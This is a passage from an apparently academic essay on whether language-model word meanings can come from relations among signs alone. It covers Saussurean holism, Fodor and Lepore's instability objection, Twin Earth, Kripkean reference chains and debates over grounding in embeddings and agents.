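Suppose a language divides the day into "morning", "afternoon" and "evening", and its speakers then adopt "noon" for the hour around twelve o'clock. "Morning" now ends earlier and "afternoon" starts later, but "evening" still covers the same hours. If a word's value is the range of hours its neighbours leave to it, only "morning" and "afternoon" have changed in value. If its value is the full list of words it differs from, "evening" has changed too, because it now also differs from "noon".

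Saussure's examples fit the first view. He would lose little by giving up the second, since every word differs from every other, and that fact alone can't distinguish one word from another.

Saussure's account of sounds also suggests he can reject the extra premise. Different pronunciations of the French *r* count as one unit because they don't affect any contrast in the language. Likewise, two English speakers may have very different beliefs about sheep while both contrast "sheep" with "mutton". The value of "sheep" would then depend on how people use words without changing every time their use does.

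Saussure also held that a language belongs to a community, so two French speakers can share a system that neither knows completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar reply, that a group's inferences determine what its members mean. Appealing to the community explains how people living at the same time can share meanings, but not how they share them with speakers of an earlier century, whose community had a somewhat different system.

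### Fodor and Lepore against Churchland

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the objection from instability in their book *Holism* (1992). They criticised, among others, Paul Churchland, who identified concepts with positions in a "state space". In his example of a space for recognising faces, each dimension stands for a feature such as the width of the nose, and similar faces are close together. He drew three dimensions but thought people probably use at least twenty.

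Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, raise three problems for this theory:

- Closeness depends on which dimensions we choose. If we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, closeness no longer predicts which faces look alike.
- Something has to give the dimensions their own meaning. If the redness dimension is about redness because red things cause certain responses in us, the concept of a dog could be about dogs for the same kind of reason, and we wouldn't need the space to explain its meaning.
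- Two people's spaces may have different dimensions. You may think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that my space lacks.

Fodor and Lepore say that similarity between spaces with different dimensions is "undefined". Word embeddings avoid the first two problems as stated, because their dimensions don't stand for features like redness. But the third still applies, since one model may use 200 dimensions and another 300.

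### Comparing distances instead of positions

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Laakso and Cottrell proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing the distances between points within each space. They published a longer version in 2000. The table uses invented positions in two networks to show why the number of dimensions need not matter.

| | Network with two units | Network with three units |
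|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| car | (0, 9) | (6, 3, −6) |

In both networks, "cat" is 3 units from "dog" and 9 from "car", and "dog" is about 9.5 from "car". The three words form the same triangle in both, even though no coordinate in one network corresponds to a coordinate in the other.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They then gave every sample to each trained network and recorded the activity of its hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. For each network, they calculated the distance between the activity patterns for each of the 196,251 pairs of samples, then correlated these distances across networks.

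To imitate species with different senses, they described the samples in four ways. Three used measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, binary digits, or patterns spread over several units. The fourth gave only each sample's number in a list sorted by colour.

Networks that used the same description but started from different random settings had correlations above 0.87. Correlations were above 0.8 between networks that used different descriptions of the light, and somewhat lower between these networks and the ones given list numbers. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others that used the same description.

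This answers the claim that similarity is undefined when the dimensions differ. The results are weaker evidence that creatures with different senses would develop similar concepts, because the three descriptions of the light were already similar, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1, and all the networks learned the same five categories from the same samples. Learning the same categories also doesn't guarantee a similar arrangement. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks given light measurements and networks given list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training.

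Churchland called their work a "decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused the space of a network, whose dimensions are neurons, with the space in their challenge, whose dimensions are features that a person attributes to things. They added that similar brain states may not have similar contents.

They also gave a counterexample. Suppose my space has dimensions only for hardness, colour and weight. Your space has the same three, and we both put rocks in the same position on them, but yours also has a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. We surely have different concepts of a rock, even though my space fits inside yours.

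The example is an objection to the idea that concepts stay the same when a small space becomes part of a larger one, but not to comparing distances, because an extra dimension changes the distances. Suppose a rock scores 9 for hardness, a brick 8 and a turtle 5. On hardness alone, the rock is 1 from the brick and 4 from the turtle. If the rock also scores 9 for being animate, the brick 0 and the turtle 6, the rock is 9.1 from the brick and 5 from the turtle. Laakso and Cottrell's measure would therefore detect the difference between us.

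Fodor and Lepore are right that a match between networks shows a match in meaning only if meaning depends on the pattern of distances. Structuralists accept that it does, but the experiment doesn't support that assumption. Neuroscientists now compare brains with networks in a similar way, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that these comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about how the systems work. This risk matters less to a structuralist, who doesn't require two systems to produce the same relations in the same way.

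### Whether similar meanings are enough

*Holism* (Block 1998) lists three replies to the instability objection. Holists can accept that changing a belief always changes a meaning, divide meaning into two factors, or replace "same meaning" with degrees of similarity. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence 1998) explains a further proposal, by the philosopher Eric Lormand, that each symbol has several meanings at once. The appeal to similarity fits embeddings best because cosine similarity comes in degrees.

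Fodor and Lepore object that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning. If we say that a husband and wife mean something similar by "cat" because both believe that cats make good pets, we assume that they mean the same by "pet", which holism rules out. If they mean only something similar by "pet", we have to explain that similarity too, and so on.

Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids this circle because it matches points by the colour sample that produced them. Researchers who compare word embeddings in one language usually match words by spelling. These methods require the same stimulus or signifier, but not the same meaning. Spelling can mislead, since German *Gift* means "poison", but comparing distances could reveal the mistake. Methods that align two spaces without matched pairs don't need the spelling.

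In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore add that similarity of meaning couldn't replace sameness of meaning even if we could define similarity. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a man in a coma is still alive. If "is dead" applied to anyone in a state similar to being dead, "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was alive.

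This is a good argument against replacing reference with similarity. But Fodor and Lepore say they know of no theory of similar meaning that also gives up ordinary reference. On the component thesis, the word "dead" can apply to exactly the same people for two speakers, even if its relations to their other words are only similar.

Two of their other arguments concern sameness of meaning within one person's language. "Brown" has to contribute the same meaning to "brown dog" and "brown cat", or we couldn't explain how people understand new phrases. And if a woman wants a diamond, a belief about how to get a zircon doesn't explain what she does, however similar the two stones are. Both points are correct, but holism allows a word to keep the same meaning across uses in one person's language at one time. A holist can therefore appeal to sameness of meaning within a person and similarity of meaning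 between people.

Communication is harder to explain when people's associations with a word aren't very similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Omaha. Someone who grew up there connects the name with streets, schools and friends, while someone who has never visited may know only that it is a city in Nebraska. They can still talk about Omaha, and the simplest explanation is that both use the name for the same city. That explanation favours the component thesis over the sufficiency thesis.

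### How stable the neighbours of a word are

How much a change in one part of a language affects the rest is partly an empirical question. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, investigated it by adding text to two collections and checking which words moved in the embedding space. They distinguish absolute instability, a change in a word's coordinates, from differential instability, a change in its distances from other words. Only differential instability matters for meaning, because rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but not the distances.

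For the first test, they counted the words within ten places of each word in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway with fewer than 1,500 words. For the second, they trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without the 21 million words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The table shows how many of each word's listed nearest neighbours stayed on the list.

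| Word | Text added | Uses before | Uses added | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | short story | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| glass | short story | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | encyclopedia | very common | very common | 10 of 10 |
| atomism | encyclopedia | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

The neighbours of "glass" changed from words such as "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words such as "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story is set in a café. The neighbours of "know" stayed in the same order, but all of its listed similarities moved a little, so its meaning still changed if every relation counts. Its similarity to "understand", for example, rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The story also added 94 new words to the vocabulary, so adding it directly tests what happens when a language gains words. Almost all the changes were tiny, but a few were large.

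Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They consider the remaining instability useful, because a theory of meaning should be able to reflect real change. Hamilton and colleagues (2016) had already used embeddings from different periods to track such changes. The neighbours of "awful", for example, changed as its meaning shifted from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible".

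The evidence is suggestive but limited, since it covers only four words. The counts for Stein's novel are raw, so very common words inflate the similarities and may make "know" look more stable than it is. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different vectors, and Grindrod and colleagues don't separate this effect from that of the added text. They cite a 2018 study by Antoniak and Mimno, which found that larger collections tend to give more stable results. Each enlarged collection also contains all of the original. Two people share much less of the language they have heard and read, so their words may differ more.

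A critic could still ask how similar two meanings have to be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues answer that success may be a matter of degree. In their example, someone asks whether you like peas, you say yes, and dinner turns out to include marrowfat peas, which you dislike. The two of you understood "peas" slightly differently, and you noticed only because it affected your dinner. They suggest, as an alternative, that researchers could measure how much difference people tolerate by recording when they complain of misunderstandings. Both answers are reasonable, but the two people in the example differ over which peas the word covers, which is a difference in reference.

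### Whether a text has only one structure

Even within a single text, the distances between words depend on how they are measured. Suppose "kitten" occurs once near "small" and once near "fed", "cat" occurs five times near each, and "teapot" occurs twice near "small" and never near "fed". Their vectors are (1, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 0). By cosine similarity, "kitten" is closer to "cat" (1.00) than to "teapot" (0.71). By straight-line distance, it is closer to "teapot" (1.4) than to "cat" (5.7), because "kitten" and "teapot" are both rare.

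Stine and Deitrick's definition of meaning allows for this because it makes meaning relative to a representation and a distance measure. Meaning also depends on the choice of symbols. For example, a researcher can use one table of word counts to compare either the words or the documents. Stine and Deitrick liken a representation to exposed film, which a photographer can develop into different pictures.

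They also treat models as signs. We can measure how much two models' structures differ, and so learn what the choice of a setting means from its effect on structure. If changing the setting leaves the structure the same, the choice has no meaning in this sense.

They trained topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of themes, on 24,378 album reviews. For each of nine numbers of topics, from 5 to 1,000, they trained ten models that differed only in their random starting point. They then compared how the models arranged 1,000 of the reviews, on a scale where 0 means the same shape. The average difference between models with the same number of topics ranged from 0.25 with 200 topics to 0.33 with 5 topics. The average difference between these models and random arrangements ranged from 0.92 to 0.996. So changing the random start noticeably affects the arrangement, but most of the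 structure stays the same. The experiment compared reviews rather than words and didn't vary the distance measure, so it doesn't show how stable word meanings are under all three choices.

If a word's meaning were its exact set of distances from other words, switching from cosine similarity to straight-line distance would change the meaning of every word in a text, even though the text stayed the same. This is a good reason to reject the strongest form of the theory, on which every difference in structure is a difference in meaning. A weaker form identifies a word's value with relations, such as the nearness of *redouter* to *craindre*, that hold under most reasonable measures and most small changes to the text. The instability objection doesn't defeat this form, but values remain somewhat vague, and someone has to decide which measures are reasonable.

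People who share values only roughly can still understand most of what they say to each other, but disagreement requires more. When one person says that Omaha is larger than Lincoln and another denies it, they disagree only if they are talking about the same two cities. Their words can be similar to any degree without guaranteeing that.

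## Whether a language model's words refer through the people who wrote its text

People who know different things about Omaha can still refer to the same city, perhaps because they all learned the name from speakers whose use of it goes back to the city. A text-only model also gets the name "Omaha" from people who used it to talk about the city. Its only input is tokens, but most of them come from text that people wrote to say something about the world, so it is debatable whether the model is a closed system.

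### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's best-known thought experiment, from 1975, is a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell it for AI researchers in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers looks, tastes and behaves like water, but its chemical composition is one he calls XYZ, not H₂O. The inhabitants speak a language that sounds just like English and call this liquid "water".

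Before chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Even then, a speaker on Earth used "water" to refer to H₂O, and her counterpart on Twin Earth used it to refer to XYZ. If the Earth speaker had travelled to Twin Earth and said "this is water" about a glass of XYZ, she would have been wrong, although she couldn't have known it.

If the libraries of the two planets matched word for word, "water" would occur near "river" and "drink" as often in one library as in the other. Word2vec would learn the same vectors from either library, given the same random start. Every relation among signs would be the same, but the referents would differ. So if reference is part of meaning, meaning consists of more than relations among signs.

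David Lewis could answer Putnam's permutation argument by rejecting unnatural referents. But this doesn't settle whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ in the Twin Earth case, because the two are equally natural and fit the same sentences.

A structuralist can reply that the two speakers mean the same thing by "water" and merely refer to different liquids. This is consistent, but it implies that meaning alone doesn't determine truth. If both speakers say "this is water" about the same glass of XYZ, on this view they mean the same thing, yet one says something false and the other something true. A theory of language that explains truth must therefore add something to the relations, which leads to the component thesis.

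A bolder reply is that "water" applied to both liquids until chemists distinguished them. Some words do seem to work like this. People long failed to tell two minerals apart, and we still call both "jade". But Mandelkern and Linzen object that scientists discovered that water was H₂O rather than changing what the word meant. The reply is also much less plausible for names. If each planet has its own Barack Obama, the name as used on Earth has never applied to both men.

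Speakers also connect "water" with words like "here", since water is the liquid in the rivers around here. The structuralist might appeal to this connection, but speakers on Twin Earth make it too. "Here" picks out different rivers because the speakers are in different places, and a speaker's location is not one of the signs in the language.

### Names and the chain of use

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) suggests what might be missing, at least for names. Someone first names a person or thing, in what Kripke called a baptism. Other people learn the name and pass it on. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to the person or thing originally named, even if most of what she believes about them is false. Mandelkern and Linzen call this picture an idealisation, because many words have messier origins.

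They give the example of Luke, who first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If the name referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

Putnam made a similar point about people who can't tell an elm from a beech. When they say "beech", they still refer to beeches, because they rely on others who know the difference.

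Suppose ants happen to leave a trail in the sand with the same shape as Luke's message. The trail isn't about Peano or anyone else. Luke has never met Peano either, so experience of Peano can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A text-only model trained on the sentence Luke read has no more experience of Peano than he does. Bender and Koller had argued that a model receives only forms, such as strings of letters. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have a history of use, which may be enough for reference even if the model has no access to that history. Reference would then depend on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense. They count its ordinary, fluent use of language as some evidence that it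 does, but don't claim to have proved it.

Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models can do this, because they are best at connections between words. Membership might also require intentions. Luke can't have to intend to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, since that was Gödel. At most, he needs an unspoken intention to use the name as others do. Small children, unlike ants, can have such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it.

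The last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply through his brainwaves. He eventually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so we readily assume that he has intentions, which a sceptic denies that models have.

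Rhee describes a stronger version of the argument, which the philosopher Steffen Koch made in 2025. Koch argues that the words in a model's output refer, at least if they are proper names or "paradigm terms", which are roughly words like "water" that people can explain by pointing to samples. He thinks the model inherits their reference from its training text and its output continues the chain. It makes sense to start with these words, because Kripke's and Putnam's arguments fit them best.

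If Koch is right, the words of text-only models refer, but this does not support the sufficiency thesis. "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of speakers links the name to the man, and neither the man nor the chain is a relation among signs. A model trained on text from Twin Earth could have the same parameters as one trained on ours, yet its "water" would refer to XYZ rather than H2O.

### The argument that models' outputs are meaningless

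Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models inherit anything. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.

They conclude that the outputs of models are meaningless, and that readers supply a substitute by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

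To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge her statement false. Her intention therefore determines which kind of bat her sentence is about, even though her listeners understand it differently.

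Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, so they think a speaker's intentions and beliefs must determine which convention applies. For example, in Canada "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in Britain it may be about a car.

These examples show that intentions can select one of a word's existing meanings, but not that words have no meaning without intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and reports what they said without knowing which kind of bat they meant. They accept that "bat" in her report gets its meaning from the earlier speaker's intention. They consider such cases rare among people, but almost everything a model writes could be like this.

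They would answer that Sita at least defers to the earlier speaker, and that Kripke himself required an intention to defer. On his account, a person inherits a name's reference only if she intends to use it for the same thing as the people she learned it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided it would be "a nice name for my pet aardvark", he wouldn't be referring to the emperor.

The intention can be implicit, which means that the speaker may be unable to put it into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain an implicit intention as a link between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and it is a thought containing the first that leads her to speak. They give three main reasons why a model can't have anything similar:

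- Tokens often don't correspond to words, and a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has are about tokens.

The first reason is mistaken about contextual embeddings, which can differ for the two kinds of bat as they do for the two kinds of bank. The second would also count against people having beliefs about what they see and hear, which they do have. Nerve cells that process sight and nerve cells that process sound both send electrical pulses, and a single pulse doesn't show which kind of cell sent it. The third reason is more serious, because it raises the question of whether learning to predict tokens can give a model states that are about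 anything other than tokens.

Kripke's aardvark example suggests a test for deference. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, then asks what Napoleon should eat and who defeated Napoleon at Waterloo. A current chatbot can answer the first question about the aardvark and the second about the emperor. To do this, it has to process the two uses of the name differently, much as Sita does with her two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the chatbot's internal states don't represent an emperor or an aardvark at all. The disagreement would then be about whether those states represent anything, and the demand for intentions would add little.

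Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, who compare models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that models do this. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts looked the same as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same parameters and produce the same outputs as a model trained on ours. They infer that a model responds to statistical patterns, not to meaning.

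But a photocopier would also fail this test. Given a page of English and an identical page of English*, it would make identical copies, and each copy would keep the meaning of its own original. So the example shows that the parameters alone don't determine what the outputs mean, which is also the lesson of Twin Earth. It doesn't show that the outputs have no meaning. A better objection to comparing models to photocopiers is that models write new sentences. Even if every word in a new sentence has inherited its reference, we need a further argument to show that the model has asserted anything by combining them.

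### How training might connect vectors to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* tries to explain how a model's internal states could be about things, without assuming that models understand language or have intentions. It first distinguishes five relations that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
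| Sensorimotor | a sensory or motor representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the way another speaker understands the word in a conversation |
| Epistemic | stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. The other kinds connect one representation with another, which leaves open how either is connected to the world. This applies even to Harnad's solution, since an image inside a system is also a representation. The paper makes an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words. Relational grounding is close to Saussure's notion of value, so the paper in effect rejects the sufficiency thesis for all but a few words.

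A state has referential grounding only if it carries information about something and has the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can refer to it because they learned about it from others. A model also gets its information from others, through the text they wrote.

The function comes from a history of selection, as it does for the frog that snaps at flies, and in a model the selection happens in training. For example, developers might ask judges which of two answers is more accurate. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's parameters to make the answer the judges chose more probable and the other less probable. According to the paper, this favours internal states that help the model to answer accurately, and so gives those states the function of tracking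 the facts.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training determined whether a model has meaning, since models are already impressive before it. The paper replies that having meaning doesn't depend on being impressive. Simple animals have internal states that are about something, and a complex system might do remarkable things without having such states.

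It also argues that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games. The model developed internal directions corresponding to whether each square was empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent. When researchers changed a square from the opponent's to the current player's in the model's internal state, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

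This shows that a model can infer the situation behind a text and use it. But the record of an Othello game completely determines the position on the board, and a piece has no role beyond the one the rules give it. Othello is like Saussure's chess in this respect, so the result is weak evidence about words like "cat". The paper also says that games are a special case.

Suppose an untrained model's random starting parameters happened to be exactly the same as those of a fully trained model. This "Swamp LLM" would answer every question just as the trained model does. But according to the paper, its states would be about nothing, because it has no history that connects it to the world or gives its states functions. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the paper's account. Those who accept it have to give up the sufficiency thesis, since the two models have all the same internal relations.

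Havlík asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding at least allows a model's output to be true or false about the world, just as a sentence in a book can be true or false even though the book understands nothing.

### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that models could inherit reference, but argues that a chain of use doesn't explain how a model applies what it has inherited. In one sentence the relevant fact about Paris may be that it is the capital of France, in another that the Louvre is there, and a third sentence may be about Paris, Texas. Rhee therefore proposes that reference involves a "referential profile", which includes the ways people describe a thing, distinguish it from others, draw conclusions about it and correct one another. Two people's profiles for Paris may differ, as long as they overlap enough for both to keep talking about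 the same city.

These profiles leave traces in people's writing. Training spreads those traces across many parameters, and the context then activates the appropriate pattern. Rhee calls the result "derivative" reference because it comes from human practice, and doesn't claim that models refer as people do.

As evidence, Rhee cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. The model receives the name as a series of tokens, but the feature corresponds to the bridge as a whole. Other researchers identified neurons in BERT that contribute to particular facts, and explored whether changing those neurons could update or erase the facts.

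These experiments show that such patterns affect what a model writes, but not that the patterns are about a bridge. A Swamp LLM with the same parameters as Claude would have the same feature, and strengthening it would produce the same sentences. If Claude's feature is about the bridge, that is because people who knew the bridge wrote about it.

### Models that learn from more than text

Many current models also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of their own actions. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt.

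Models trained on photographs or on human ratings for accuracy don't get meaning from differences between words alone. A photograph of a cat looks the way it does partly because of the cat. If a model that learned from photographs uses "cat" well, we can't tell how much it learned from relations between words. Ratings for accuracy also depend on what the raters know about the world. The best evidence about what differences between words can do therefore comes from models trained only on text, such as BERT, although the people who wrote that text were referring to things.

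*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions, but according to the paper, this probably gives its states no function beyond the matching. Twin Earth is another reason to think images aren't sufficient, because photographs of its rivers would look exactly like photographs of ours. Two models trained on text and pictures, one on each planet, could therefore be identical while their words for water referred to different liquids. Images do, however, add a causal route from cats to the model that doesn't depend on anyone's description of a cat.

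Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't always ground the model's words either. In the 2022 project SayCan, a language model divided requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the paper concludes that the robot contributed nothing to the model's grounding.

In a 2020 experiment, Felix Hill, later Piantadosi's co-author, and several colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room, where it looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". They then moved the objects around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it picked up the right object. Here the training itself connected the word with an object, though only a virtual one.

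Developers can train a coding agent in a similar way, by rewarding it when its programs pass their tests. When asked to delete a file, the agent acts on the file and receives the result as new input. Such an agent has counterparts of Sellars's transitions from perception into language and from language into action, which a text-only model lacks. It may even meet Nunes and Antunes's requirement that an agent experience the situations in which a symbol is relevant to its goals. That could ground "file" but not "Peano", because Peano died in 1932. For his name, the agent has to rely on earlier writers, as Luke does.
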